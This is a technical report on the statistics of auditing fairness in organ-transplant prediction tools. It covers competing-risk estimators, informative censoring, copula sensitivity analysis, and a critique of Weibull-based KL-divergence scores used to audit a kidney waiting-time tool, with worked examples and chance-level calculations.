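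There are two ways to describe the risk of a competing event. The cause-specific hazard is the rate of one type of event among patients who are still waiting. The cumulative incidence is the share of all patients who have had that type of event by time t:

F_k(t) = ∫ S(u) · h_k(u) du, from 0 to t

Here h_k is the cause-specific hazard of event k, and S(u) is the probability of having had no event of any type by time u. A higher transplant rate lowers S(u), so it lowers the cumulative incidence of death even if the hazard of death stays the same.

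Suppose transplant candidates in groups A and B have the same constant hazard of death, 0.01 per month. The hazard of a transplant is 0.05 per month in group A and 0.02 in group B. After three years, 15% of group A and 22% of group B have died on the waiting list. A Kaplan-Meier estimate that treats transplants as censoring gives a three-year risk of death of 30% in both groups, which is the risk they would face if nobody received a transplant.

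Group B's extra deaths come entirely from its slower access to transplants. The 30% figure is the right comparison for checking whether a model of survival without a transplant treats the groups alike. This applies to the kidney tool's three-year graph, which describes survival without a transplant. To assess how many candidates die waiting, the auditor should compare 15% with 22%.

Statisticians disagree about whether the first approach is acceptable. Gaynor and Guerra (2024), in *Competing Risks Analysis of Kidney Transplant Waitlist Outcomes*, say that one minus Kaplan-Meier "does not represent any probability" when events compete, and that nobody should use it. Schwab, Elmer and colleagues (2024), in *Selection Bias in Reporting of Median Waiting Times in Organ Transplantation*, accept it for a hypothetical question, such as the risk of death if transplantation were unavailable. Schwab's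 position is more useful for auditing a tool that predicts survival without a transplant, but the estimate is valid only if patients who receive transplants would otherwise have had the same risk as those still waiting.

To estimate actual outcomes, Schwab and colleagues recommend the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which extends Kaplan-Meier to several types of event. Its estimated shares of patients transplanted, dead, removed and still waiting add up to 100% at every time point. Schwab and colleagues applied it to 3,643 candidates who joined Swiss waiting lists between 2018 and 2023.

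| Median wait, in years | Kidney | Liver |
|---|---|---|
| Among transplant recipients only | 1.34 | 0.52 |
| Kaplan-Meier, with deaths and removals censored | 2.93 | 1.16 |
| Aalen-Johansen | 3.10 | 1.32 |

Most of the error comes from looking only at recipients, which leaves out everyone still waiting. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is only 5% too short for kidneys, but 12% too short for livers, where death and removal are more common. In a fairness audit, this bias would be larger for groups that lose more candidates to death or removal, so it could hide part of an older group's longer wait.

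The error can also run in the other direction when the event is an illness. *The Effect of Age on Performance of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* found that treating earlier deaths as censoring overestimated how many patients develop kidney failure, and that the overestimate grew with age. An equation that ignores death can therefore seem well calibrated for younger patients but overstate how many older patients will develop kidney failure.

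Competing events also make Weibull curves less suitable, because a Weibull model implies that everyone eventually has the event, while a cumulative incidence usually levels off below 100%. In the Swiss liver data, 40% of candidates had a transplant within one year and 63% within two. A Weibull curve through those two points has k = 0.96 and predicts 91% by year five, but the actual figure was 69%, because 17% of candidates had died and 12% had left the list for other reasons. An auditor who wants a parametric model should fit a hazard for each type of event and combine them using the formula above.

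### A reversed ranking on the US kidney list

The choice of measure can change which racial group seems at higher risk. In *Waiting-List and early posttransplant prognosis among ethnoracial groups*, Wu, Lv and colleagues (2023) studied 516,451 US kidney candidates who joined the list between 2004 and 2020, and counted removal for becoming too sick together with death.

| | White candidates | Black candidates |
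|---|---|---|
| Died or became too sick, whole study | 20.0% | 21.1% |
| Same outcome within 3 years, Kaplan-Meier with transplants censored | 23.2% | 16.6% |
| Received a transplant, whole study | 49.6% | 40.5% |

Black candidates did slightly worse than White candidates by the raw share, but White candidates did much worse by the Kaplan-Meier estimate. White candidates were more likely to receive a transplant, which removed many of them from the list before they could die on it.

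The first two rows cover different periods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of competing events. Black candidates also tended to wait longer, so they were at risk of dying on the list for longer. An Aalen-Johansen estimate at three years for both groups would be fairer to compare with the Kaplan-Meier figures.

The Kaplan-Meier figures may also be biased, because the candidates who left the list through transplantation were less likely to have diabetes. Among White candidates, 36.0% had diabetes when they joined the list, compared with 28.5% of those who received a transplant. Among Black candidates, the figures were 43.1% and 36.6%. Treating transplant recipients as ordinary censored patients probably overstates the risk the whole group would have faced without transplants, and the overstatement may be greater for White candidates because more of them received transplants.

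This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. After adjusting for age, diabetes, time on dialysis and other characteristics, Wu and colleagues still found that Black candidates' hazard was 0.67 times that of White candidates. But the adjustment used characteristics recorded mainly at listing, and a patient's health can change considerably during a wait of years.

### When sicker patients leave first

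Liver lists tend to have the opposite bias, because allocation systems often give priority to the sickest patients. *Liver Transplantation for T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma during the COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that, under the US-developed MELD score, patients at the highest risk of death generally also have the highest transplant rate. Censoring these patients at transplantation leaves a healthier group under observation, which leads to underestimating the risk of death without a transplant.

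This is informative censoring, in which a patient's departure is related to when the event would have happened. It can create a difference between identical groups. Suppose half the patients in each group are frail, with a hazard of death of 0.04 per month, and half are robust, with a hazard of 0.01. Everyone in group A stays under observation, but frail patients in group B leave at a rate of 0.10 per month.

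Without these departures, 42% of each group would die within two years. Kaplan-Meier gives the correct figure for group A but 32% for group B, because robust patients make up a growing share of those still under observation in group B. A perfectly calibrated model would seem to overestimate group B's risk by about 10 percentage points. If the auditor adjusted the model to match the Kaplan-Meier estimate, it would underestimate that group's risk.

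Patients removed from the waiting list for being too sick may die shortly afterward. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* therefore counts patients who die within 90 days of removal as if they had died when they left the list. This correction requires data on deaths after removal, and it will work less well for a group whose data are less complete.

### Shared follow-up and censoring weights

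The simplest remedy is to compare groups only over a period when both have enough patients under observation. In the constant-rate example, cutting the second group's follow-up from 24 months to 6 would give both groups a rate of 0.028. This would remove the false difference, but the model would still be wrong for both groups, predicting 29% at 12 months instead of 50%.

Kaplan-Meier curves don't assume a distribution family such as the Weibull. In that example, the groups' curves would agree over the first six months, and the group with short follow-up would have no estimate after that. If the auditor cares about waits of two years, no method can estimate the missing 18 months without assuming what happens in them. Where events compete, the auditor should use Aalen-Johansen curves for actual outcomes. Neither type of curve corrects for sicker patients leaving first.

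Weighting can correct for differences in censoring between groups within the shared period. If only half of a group remains uncensored at month 10, a patient who has the event at that time counts twice, once for themselves and once for a similar patient who was censored earlier. In the example where patients join gradually, such weights would give both groups the same fitted rate over the first 18 months, 0.067, although that rate is still wrong.

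For cross-group concordance, Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of remaining uncensored separately in each group. They weight a pair by 1/(K_A(t)·K_B(t)), where t is the time of the earlier event and K_A(t) and K_B(t) are the probabilities for groups A and B at that time. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B remain uncensored at month 12, a pair whose earlier event happens at month 12 gets a weight of 1/(0.8·0.5) = 2.5.

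These weights become unstable when few patients remain. If K falls to 2%, one patient counts as 50, so Wang and colleagues stop counting at a shared time limit before either probability gets close to zero. With a five-year limit, the concordance index doesn't measure how well the model orders later events.

Unequal censoring can also distort Brier scores. In Do and colleagues' formula, a patient censored before the horizon adds no error but still counts in the total. The earlier tool, which correctly gives everyone a 50% risk, scores 0.25 with complete data but 0.15 if 40% of a group leave observation immediately. Lower scores are better, so the group with less information would seem to have better predictions. Weighting the remaining patients fixes this if the departures are unrelated to risk.

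The main limitation of group-specific weights is that they assume censoring is independent of both the event time and the predicted risk within each group. In the example with frail patients, weights calculated for group B as a whole would still give a two-year mortality of 32%. Separate weights for frail and robust patients would recover the correct 42%, but only if the data recorded who was frail.

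On real waiting lists, weighting for unequal follow-up usually involves measurements taken after registration. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* explains that later laboratory results affect both a patient's survival and their chance of leaving the list through transplantation or removal. The paper calculates the weights from models of these departures, so errors in those models make the weights wrong. When the weights are based on a Weibull model, as in the original UK liver score, the Weibull assumption can affect the results even if the survival model is a Cox model.

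### Testing assumptions about unobserved event times

Sometimes the data don't contain the characteristics that explain why patients leave. The auditor can then assume different strengths of dependence between the two event times and see how much the comparison changes. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, does this using a copula, a function that combines two separate survival functions into a joint one:

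P(T > t, C > c) = C_τ(S(t), G(c))

T is the time to the event of interest, C is the time to the event that prevents it, and S and G are their survival functions. Kendall's tau, τ, measures how strongly the two times are associated. If τ is 0.5, then for two randomly chosen patients, the one with the earlier T also has the earlier C 75% of the time. τ can't be determined from the data, because each patient's record shows only whichever event came first.

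The method starts with the observed cumulative incidences of both events. It moves forward in small time steps and, for an assumed τ, calculates the values of S and G that would have produced those incidences. When both events happen within the same step, the calculation gives a range, and Plečko uses the midpoint. The range shrinks as the steps get shorter.

The earlier example with equal hazards of death shows how much the assumption can matter. The observed hazard of death is 0.01 per month in both groups, but group A gets transplants faster. The table gives the three-year risk of death without transplants under several assumptions. Clayton and Gumbel are two common families of copulas.

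| Assumption | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent times | 30% | 30% |
| Clayton, τ = 0.1 | 36% | 32% |
| Clayton, τ = 0.5 | 73% | 47% |
| Gumbel, τ = 0.5 | 59% | 46% |

All four rows fit the same observed deaths and transplants. Positive dependence means that patients who received transplants would have tended to die early without them. Group A has more of these patients, so assuming positive dependence raises its estimated risk more. Even with τ fixed at 0.5, switching the copula family changes group A's estimate by 14 points.

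Plečko applied the method to 249,958 patients admitted to Australian intensive care units between January 2023 and July 2024, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. The outcome was hypothetical readmission to intensive care if death did not prevent it. Patients who die early might also have needed readmission early, since both can result from severe illness or frailty. Plečko therefore used positive τ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8.

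Indigenous patients had a higher estimated burden of readmission, and the difference grew over time, but Plečko cautions that the confidence bounds don't allow definite conclusions about effect sizes. For deaths, the paper treated censoring as non-informative because it resulted from the date of data extraction. The same dataset can therefore need a sensitivity analysis for one outcome but not another.

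The copula family remains an assumption, as Plečko acknowledges, and varying τ alone doesn't test it. An auditor should try more than one family and let τ differ between groups, because hospitals may transplant sick patients, or remove them from the waiting list, sooner in one group than in another. If plausible choices reverse the ranking of the groups, the data don't show which group is at higher risk in the hypothetical world. The auditor can still report the cumulative incidence of each observed event, which doesn't depend on τ.

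## Scoring fairness by the divergence between Weibull distributions

Telukunta and colleagues avoid the problem of censoring by leaving event times out of their audit. They compare only the kidney tool's predictions, which exist for every candidate, and score each comparison between two groups by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between fitted Weibull distributions.

### From predictions to a score

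The audit covers ten deceased donors, six from 2021 and four from 2022, with ten potential recipients for each. Every list includes one or two people who received a kidney from that donor. Telukunta and colleagues chose the others to match the age, race and gender of everyone matched with the donor. They ran the tool on all 100 recipients, using its waiting-time predictions for kidneys with a KDPI below 30. They then calculated the basic score in five steps:

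1. Collect each recipient's predicted time to next offer and predicted risk of dying before it.
2. Divide the recipients into two groups, such as men and women.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to each group's predicted waits, and another to its predicted risks.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the groups' waiting-time curves, and between their risk curves.
5. Add the two divergences.

The paper doesn't say how they fitted the curves. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Minimum message length inference of the Weibull distribution*, set out for n complete observations y. The shape k is the solution of the first equation, and the scale λ follows from the second:

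1/k = Σ y^k ln y / Σ y^k - (1/n) Σ ln y

λ^k = (1/n) Σ y^k

If group A's predictions have density p and group B's have density q, the KL divergence from A to B is

KL(A‖B) = ∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) dx

The logarithm compares how probable a prediction is under each group's curve, and the integral averages this over the members of group A. The result is zero if the curves are identical and positive otherwise.

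For two Weibull distributions, the integral has an exact solution, so nobody needs to compute it numerically. Telukunta and colleagues take the formula from a 2014 paper by Bauckhage and Manshaei. Bauckhage (2013), in *Computing the Kullback-Leibler Divergence between two Weibull Distributions*, had already derived it:

KL(A‖B) = ln(k_A/λ_A^k_A) - ln(k_B/λ_B^k_B) + (k_A - k_B)(ln λ_A - γ/k_A) + (λ_A/λ_B)^k_B · Γ(k_B/k_A + 1) - 1

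Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and Γ is the gamma function. The logarithm of p(x)/q(x) contains constants and three terms that vary with x: ln x, (x/λ_B)^k_B and (x/λ_A)^k_A. Their averages over group A are, in order, ln λ_A - γ/k_A, the expression with the gamma function, and 1.

The paper's example lists ten recipients, enough to try the calculation for gender. This table uses maximum likelihood fits to the seven men and three women.

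| Prediction | Men | Women | KL, men first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (months) | k = 3.0, λ = 26.6 | k = 2.1, λ = 14.0 | 1.35 |
| Risk of death (%) | k = 1.8, λ = 21.8 | k = 0.96, λ = 7.2 | 0.87 |

The total is 2.22, while the published gender score for all 100 recipients is 0.09. Two of the three women on this list are under 55, compared with one of the seven men, so age probably explains most of the apparent gender difference.

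An age score for this list is impossible to calculate. The two recipients aged 50 or under both have a displayed wait of 6 months, and a Weibull distribution fitted to identical values has no finite shape parameter.

### Adding waits and risks

Adding the two divergences gives the divergence between the groups' joint distributions only if predicted wait and predicted risk are independent within each group. Telukunta and colleagues say they are, and neither model uses the other's output. But the displayed risk is the risk over the predicted wait, so it tends to be higher when the predicted wait is longer. The two models also share inputs, including time on dialysis. Among the seven men in the example, the correlation between predicted wait and predicted risk is 0.54.

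If one group has both longer waits and higher risks, the sum of the two divergences will tend to count part of the same difference twice. In the extreme case where the wait completely determines the risk in the same way in both groups, the correct joint divergence is that of the waits alone, and the sum is double that.

The sum can also miss a difference between the groups. Suppose two groups have identical distributions of waits and identical distributions of risks, but the highest-risk candidates have the longest waits in one group and the shortest waits in the other. The score would be zero, although surgeons would see very different combinations of predictions in the two groups.

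Another problem with the risk curves is that a Weibull variable can exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. This hardly matters when predicted risks are mostly below 35%, as in the example. But a fitted curve with a median of 50% and a shape of 1.5 would put 14% of the group above 100%.

### Reading the size of a divergence

When both groups have the same shape k, the formula reduces to

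KL(A‖B) = r - 1 - ln r, where r = (λ_A/λ_B)^k

The number r is the hazard ratio of the two fitted distributions, with group B's hazard in the numerator. It isn't the ratio of the rates at which candidates receive offers, because the distributions describe predictions rather than event times.

| Hazard ratio r | KL, A first | KL, B first | A's predictions relative to B's, k = 1 | A's predictions relative to B's, k = 3 |
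|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.095 | 0.072 | 1.5 times | 1.14 times |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.193 | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| 5 | 2.39 | 0.81 | 5 times | 1.71 times |
| 20 | 16.0 | 2.05 | 20 times | 2.71 times |

An auditor can't convert a divergence into months without knowing the shape, as the last two columns show. A divergence of 0.307 could mean that one group's predicted waits are twice as long as the other's, or only 26% longer. When predictions vary little within each group, k is large and even a small difference between the groups produces a high score.

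The order of the groups also matters, especially when the shapes differ. If the earlier two Weibull curves, with medians of 12 months and shapes of 1 and 2, are used as distributions of predicted waits, the divergence is 1.40 with the k = 1 group first and 0.33 with the k = 2 group first. In the k = 1 group, 12.5% of predictions exceed 36 months, but under the other group's curve only 0.2% would. These long predictions get much more weight when the k = 1 group comes first, because the divergence averages over the first group's predictions and the k = 2 group has hardly any that long.

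An auditor who compared median predictions would find no difference between these two groups, but the KL divergence is clearly above zero in both directions. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) warn in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* that simpler measures based on averages can miss harmful differences in how widely predictions vary.

The divergence does not depend on the unit of time. Converting months to days multiplies both scales by the same number, so the ratio λ_A/λ_B and the shapes stay the same. This is convenient when adding a divergence for waits to one for risks, but it also means that the score doesn't reflect absolute differences in time. Predicted waits of 10 and 20 days give the same divergence as waits of 10 and 20 months, if the shapes are the same.

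Any divergence can be expressed as a ratio of probabilities. If KL(A‖B) is 0.307, predictions from group A are on average (geometric mean) e^0.307, or 1.36, times as probable under A's curve as under B's.

An auditor could apply the same formula to curves fitted to actual event times, but censoring would then matter again. Makalic and Schmidt show that, if observation stops at time c and the shapes are equal, the divergence is multiplied by the share of group A whose event happens by c. If only half of that group has had an offer by then, the divergence for r = 2 is 0.153 instead of 0.307.

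### Conditioning on the surgeon's decision

The five steps produce the independence score. For separation and sufficiency, Telukunta and colleagues need an outcome, and they use the surgeon's decision z, which is 1 if the recipient received the kidney and 0 if not. With R standing for a recipient's pair of predictions, their three scores are:

- Independence: KL(P(R | A) ‖ P(R | B))
- Separation: KL(P(R | z, A) ‖ P(R | z, B)), averaged over the two values of z
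- Sufficiency: KL(P(z | R, A) ‖ P(z | R, B))

Computing separation means repeating the Weibull calculation for recipients who got the kidney and for those who didn't, then weighting each result by that group's share of all recipients. Only one or two people on each list of ten received a transplant, so the result for those who didn't gets 80% to 90% of the weight.

Sufficiency reverses the conditioning. It requires the probability of a transplant given the predictions, which Telukunta and colleagues obtain from Bayes' theorem:

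P(z | R, A) = P(z | A) · f_T(z) · f_D(z) / Σ P(z' | A) · f_T(z') · f_D(z')

The sum covers both possible decisions. f_T(z) is the fitted Weibull density of the recipient's predicted wait among members of group A with decision z, and f_D(z) is the corresponding density for the predicted risk of death. Suppose 10% of group A received a transplant, and the product of the two densities at a particular predicted wait and risk of death is twice as high for them as for the rest of the group. The probability of a transplant given those predictions is 0.1·2/(0.1·2 + 0.9·1), or 18%. If the probability in group B is 10%, the divergence for that pair of predictions is 0.03. The paper doesn't explain how it combines the divergences for different pairs into one score.

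The result also depends on how Telukunta and colleagues built the lists. A donor's kidneys can match thousands of candidates, but at most two candidates receive one. If 2 candidates in 1,000 received a kidney and the densities stayed the same, the probability of a transplant would be 0.4% instead of 18%. A sufficiency score from lists of ten therefore doesn't apply to the full list of candidates.

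Other researchers define separation and sufficiency by actual outcomes. Steinberg and colleagues, whose work inspired the kidney scores, condition on the true value of the quantity the model predicts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) uses the same definitions, and Wang and colleagues judge separation by the patient's event. For the kidney tool, the true values would be how long the candidate waited for another offer and whether they died first.

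Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* that fairness studies of kidney placement have used surgeons' decisions because recording true outcomes takes years of follow-up. They also warn that this ignores the experts' own biases. Their paper audited a different tool, which predicted whether a kidney would be accepted for a given recipient, so the surgeon's decision was the natural outcome to use there, but it is a poor substitute for a waiting time or a death.

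If a tool predicts the same distribution of waits and risks for two groups, and surgeons accept kidneys at the same rate in both groups for every combination of predictions, all three scores are zero. The scores are calculated without actual waiting times, so they stay at zero even if one group waits twice as long as the other, in which case the predictions are badly wrong for at least one group.

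Even if the tool were perfectly accurate, the sufficiency score would rise if surgeons were less willing to accept kidneys for older candidates than for younger ones with the same predictions. An auditor might then blame the tool for the surgeons' behaviour. Telukunta and colleagues accurately describe sufficiency as predictions being equally well calibrated to surgeons' decisions, which differs from calibration to patients' outcomes.

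Even as a record of surgeons' decisions, z is imperfect. According to the instructions given to survey participants, the kidney goes to the highest-ranked candidate who accepts it, so a candidate further down the list can have z = 0 even if no surgeon refused the kidney for them.

The decisions also date from 2021 and 2022, before the tool's national launch, and Telukunta and colleagues added the predictions afterwards. Apart from surgeons in the 2022 pilot, the people making these decisions hadn't seen the predictions. The scores are therefore little evidence of how surgeons respond to the tool.

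### The published scores

In each comparison, Telukunta and colleagues put the group they consider advantaged first: men, recipients who aren't Black, and recipients aged 50 or under.

| Comparison | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: men, women | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Race: all other races, Black | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Age: 50 or under, over 50 | 4.10 | 3.66 | 1.08 |

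The age difference is far larger than the others on all three scores. The independence score of 4.10 for age means that a younger recipient's pair of predictions is typically about 60 times as probable under the younger group's curves as under the older group's. For gender, the corresponding ratio is 1.09.

If waits and risks contribute equally to the age score and the shapes are the same in both groups, each term is 2.05, which corresponds to the last row of the earlier table with the older group as A. If k is also 3, as it was for the men's waits in the worked example, the older group's predicted waits are about 2.7 times as long as the younger group's. This is plausible, given how much longer the older candidates' predicted waits were on that list. Under the same assumptions, putting the older group first would have raised the score from 4.10 to about 32 without changing the predictions.

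Treated the same way, the gender score of 0.09 corresponds to predictions about 10% longer or shorter for women than for men. The direction can't be read from the score because a divergence has no sign. An auditor should therefore publish the fitted shapes and scales, or at least each group's median predictions, alongside the scores.

Sufficiency scores need a different scale because they compare probabilities of a yes/no decision. If the probability of a transplant were 15% for men and 20% for women with the same predictions, the score would be 0.008, close to the published 0.01. For race, 15% against 23% would give 0.02. The age score of 1.08 would require about 50% for younger recipients and 3% for older ones. A difference that large is hard to believe when at most 20 of the 100 recipients received a kidney. The score may be this high because few people in one group have predictions typical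 of the other, so the Bayes step relies on the far tails of the fitted curves.

The separation scores for gender and race are higher than the independence scores. Telukunta and colleagues interpret this as a sign of different error rates given the surgeon's decision. But the calculation can't detect errors, because it never compares a prediction with an actual wait or death.

The published scores also conflict with each other. If an auditor computed all three from the same joint distribution of predictions and decisions, averaging over group A each time, they would satisfy this identity:

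independence + sufficiency = separation + KL(P(z | A) ‖ P(z | B))

The last term can't be negative, so separation can't exceed the sum of the other two scores. Yet separation is 0.30 for gender, where the other two add up to 0.10, and 0.23 for race, where they add up to 0.15. Telukunta and colleagues weight separation by the decisions in both groups combined, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

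Most of it probably comes from the curve fitting. A mixture of two different Weibull distributions is generally not a Weibull distribution, so if the curves for transplanted and untransplanted women are right, the curve for all women usually can't be right. Some of the curves are also fitted to very few people. The 100 recipients include 25 who are Black and between 10 and 20 who received a kidney, so only a handful of Black recipients may have z = 1. Makalic and Schmidt found that maximum likelihood overestimates the shape in small samples. When the true shape was 1, the average estimate was 1.17 with 10 observations and 1.03 with 50. An overestimated shape makes the predictions within each group look more alike than they are, which tends to raise the divergence between groups. None of this establishes whether the gender and race scores exceed what chance would produce.

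### Reasons for choosing the Weibull

Telukunta and colleagues state in their method that the tool's predictions follow a Weibull distribution, but they don't report testing this. They discuss the assumption as a limitation and give three reasons for it: the tool is based on a Cox model, researchers have often used the Weibull distribution in kidney transplantation, and it appears in studies of breast cancer, COVID-19 and ageing. They acknowledge that the distribution might not fit the tool's predictions in some practical conditions.

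The first reason applies at most to the risk of death, since the waiting-time model is log-logistic. Even for that risk, a Cox model doesn't imply that its predictions follow any particular distribution across patients. The kidney studies they cite include a 2010 paper by Inbal Yahav and Galit Shmueli. In the related *Outcomes Matter*, Yahav and Shmueli estimate how long patients would survive without a transplant, which concerns event times rather than the spread of a tool's predictions.

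A better argument for the Weibull is convenience. Steinberg and colleagues point out that comparing continuous predictions requires either assuming a family of distributions or estimating the densities numerically. When groups are small, the Weibull's two parameters are much easier to estimate than a density of unknown form, and the formula for the divergence takes one line of code.

Some alternatives don't need the Weibull assumption. Steinberg and colleagues train a classifier to identify a person's group from the prediction, and use its performance to estimate the mutual information between prediction and group. They divide this estimate by its maximum, so that 0 means the predictions carry no information about group membership and 1 means they determine it completely. This score is easier to interpret than a KL divergence, which has no upper limit, but it depends on how good the classifier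 is.

The score can also easily be made independent of the order of the groups. Bauckhage suggests averaging the divergences in the two directions, which gives 0.86 for the pair with equal medians. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each group's predictions with those of the whole population and averages the results, weighting by group size. This equals Steinberg and colleagues' mutual information before they divide it by its maximum. For two groups of equal size, it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

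## Checking whether a Weibull-based score can be trusted

A gender score of 0.09 could reflect a real difference between men's and women's predictions, but it could also come from badly fitting curves or from the choice of 100 recipients. Telukunta and colleagues publish no fitted shapes or scales, no tests of fit and no intervals around the scores, so readers can't tell which from the paper. They do publish each group's share of the recipients and the predictions for one donor's list, which are enough for the rough checks below. These calculations are not in the paper.

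### Whether the predictions look Weibull

The mix of patients determines how predicted waits vary across a group, and nothing in the waiting-time model makes a Weibull distribution likely. If many characteristics each change the predicted wait by a small factor, the predictions will be roughly log-normal (their logarithms will follow a normal distribution). If one or two characteristics dominate, the predictions will form clumps.

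The ten predicted waits in the published list look clumped. A Weibull distribution fitted to them by maximum likelihood (k = 2.2, λ = 23 months) puts a third of predictions between 10 and 19 months, where the list has none. Ten people are too few to rule out a Weibull distribution, but the gap separates younger from older candidates, so it could well recur in any gender or racial group that includes both.

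Choosing the wrong distribution family can change the score a lot. Suppose two groups have log-normal predictions with the same spread, and their medians are three standard deviations apart on the log scale. The true divergence is 4.5 in both directions. Weibull curves fitted to the same predictions give 2.05 with the shorter-waiting group first and 16 with the longer-waiting group first. If waits and risks both differed this much, the Weibull score would be 4.10, the same as the published figure for age, while the correct sum would be 9.0. Age would still have by far the largest score, but the size of that score would mean little.

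An auditor can check whether each group's predictions follow a Weibull distribution by plotting ln(-ln S) against ln t, as described earlier for event times. This is easier than checking event times because no prediction is censored. The standard critical values for many formal tests assume that the analyst knew k and λ in advance, which makes the tests too lenient when both were estimated from the same data. The auditor can get correct critical values by drawing samples from the fitted distribution, refitting a Weibull to each one and recording the misfit. The auditor should use unrounded predictions rather than the whole months the tool displays.

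The check applies only to the version of the tool that produced the predictions. In the presentation *Transplant Decision Making Tools*, the tool's developers, McCulloh, Zenner and colleagues (2023), report that a revised model went into use on 7 December 2022, during the pilot. They also say that changes to the national allocation system will require them to rebuild the models.

### Predicted risks and their link to waits

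Weibull curves fitted to predicted risks can extend above 100%, but this hardly matters for the published list because the curves for men and women each place fewer than one in 100,000 predictions above that limit.

For groups with much higher risks, a simple remedy is to replace each risk p with the cumulative hazard, -ln(1-p), which has no upper limit. A risk of 35% becomes 0.43 and a risk of 99% becomes 4.6. This doesn't change the true KL divergence between the groups, because both groups' predictions go through the same one-to-one transformation. The transformed values may not follow a Weibull distribution either, so they need their own test of fit.

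The score also treats predicted waits and risks as independent, although the tool calculates each risk over the predicted wait. Across the ten published recipients, the correlation between the two predictions is 0.73.

The correlation within each group is what matters for the score. It is -0.19 among the seven recipients aged 68 and over, so most of the overall correlation comes from age. Adding the divergences may therefore be acceptable when comparing age groups but misleading when comparing men with women, or Black recipients with others, because each of those groups includes people of different ages.

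To see how large the error could be, suppose the logarithms of both predictions are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.73 in each group. If one group has longer waits and higher risks by the same number of standard deviations, the sum is 1.73 times the joint divergence. If that group's risks are instead lower by the same amount, the sum is 27% of the joint divergence.

### The score that chance alone produces

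Suppose two groups' predictions come from the same Weibull distribution. The fitted curves will still differ a little because the samples differ. A divergence can't be negative, so these chance differences always push the score above zero. When the fitted parameters θ₁ and θ₂ are close,

KL ≈ ½ (θ₁ - θ₂)ᵀ I (θ₁ - θ₂)

Here θ stands for the pair (k, λ), and I is the Fisher information in one observation, a matrix that describes how precisely the data determine the parameters. Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias*, give this matrix and its inverse. In large samples, estimates from n observations have covariance I⁻¹/n, so the difference between two groups' estimates has covariance I⁻¹(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). When we average over samples, I and I⁻¹ cancel and leave a contribution of 1 from each of the two parameters:

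average KL ≈ ½ · 2 · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

The result depends only on the group sizes, not on k or λ. *Hypothesis Testing in Speckled Data with Stochastic Distances* (Nascimento, Cintra and Frery, 2012) uses a more general version of this result to compare regions of radar images. If two groups have the same distribution, 2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times the divergence approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as the family has parameters. The Weibull family has two parameters, so the average matches the formula above. The chi-square distribution can also be used to estimate how often chance produces a much larger score.

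The kidney score adds two divergences, so its chance level is 2(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With 62 men and 38 women, that is 0.085.

For separation, the chance level doubles. If a share p of each group received a kidney, the chance divergence among those patients is 1/p times as large as in the full sample. Their weight in the score is p, so they contribute as much as the full sample would. The patients who didn't receive a kidney contribute the same amount again.

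| Comparison (group sizes) | Score | Published | Average by chance | Chance exceeds this 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (62, 38) | Independence | 0.09 | 0.085 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Gender (62, 38) | Separation | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Race (75, 25) | Independence | 0.13 | 0.107 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Race (75, 25) | Separation | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.41 to 0.51 |
| Age (50, 50) | Independence | 4.10 | 0.08 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
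| Age (50, 50) | Separation | 3.66 | 0.16 | 0.31 to 0.38 |

In the last column, the lower figure applies if the chance divergences for waits and risks are unrelated, and the higher figure applies if they are always equal. The averages are the same in both cases.

The age scores are far higher than chance could produce, but chance could explain the gender and race scores. If men's and women's predictions had the same distribution, about 35% of samples this size would give an independence score of 0.09 or more. For race, about 30% would give 0.13 or more. The gender separation score of 0.30 is the least likely of these to arise by chance, but roughly 8% to 13% of samples would still give one that high.

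For race, the separation score exceeds the independence score by 0.10, and the doubling of the chance level accounts for all of that.

### How far to trust the chance levels

The table assumes that Telukunta and colleagues pooled all 100 recipients. Their algorithm for learning participants' preferences computes scores for each list of ten, but the published scores almost certainly aren't averages over these lists. On a list with six men and four women, the chance level would be 0.83, and an average of ten such scores could hardly be as low as 0.09.

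The table also assumes that recipients are independent of one another. But recipients on the same list all matched the same donor, so they tend to share characteristics such as blood type, which is an input to the waiting-time model.

If the predictions aren't Weibull, the chance level changes. For log-normal predictions, it would be about 1.7 times as high, or 0.145 for gender and 0.18 for race. Both published independence scores would then be below the chance average.

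The large-sample formula is least reliable for small subgroups. If 15 of the 100 recipients got a kidney, perhaps 4 of them were Black. Makalic and Schmidt's formula gives an upward bias of roughly 1.38k/n in the fitted shape, so the shape for a group of 4 would be at least a third too high on average. Even if k were known to be 1 and only λ had to be estimated, the average divergence between groups of 11 and 4 would be 0.25, compared with 0.17 from the large-sample formula. The true chance levels for separation are therefore probably higher than the table shows.

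When k is also estimated, the exact average score is infinite, because a few samples contain nearly identical predictions and produce enormous scores. The formula gives the average of the large-sample distribution, which leaves out these rare cases.

A score near the chance level doesn't show that the groups' predictions are the same. With 62 men and 38 women, the true score must be about 0.25 for an 80% chance of detecting a gender difference. If k = 1, the groups' predicted waits and risks each differ by about 65% at that score. If k = 3, an 18% difference in predicted waits is enough to produce it.

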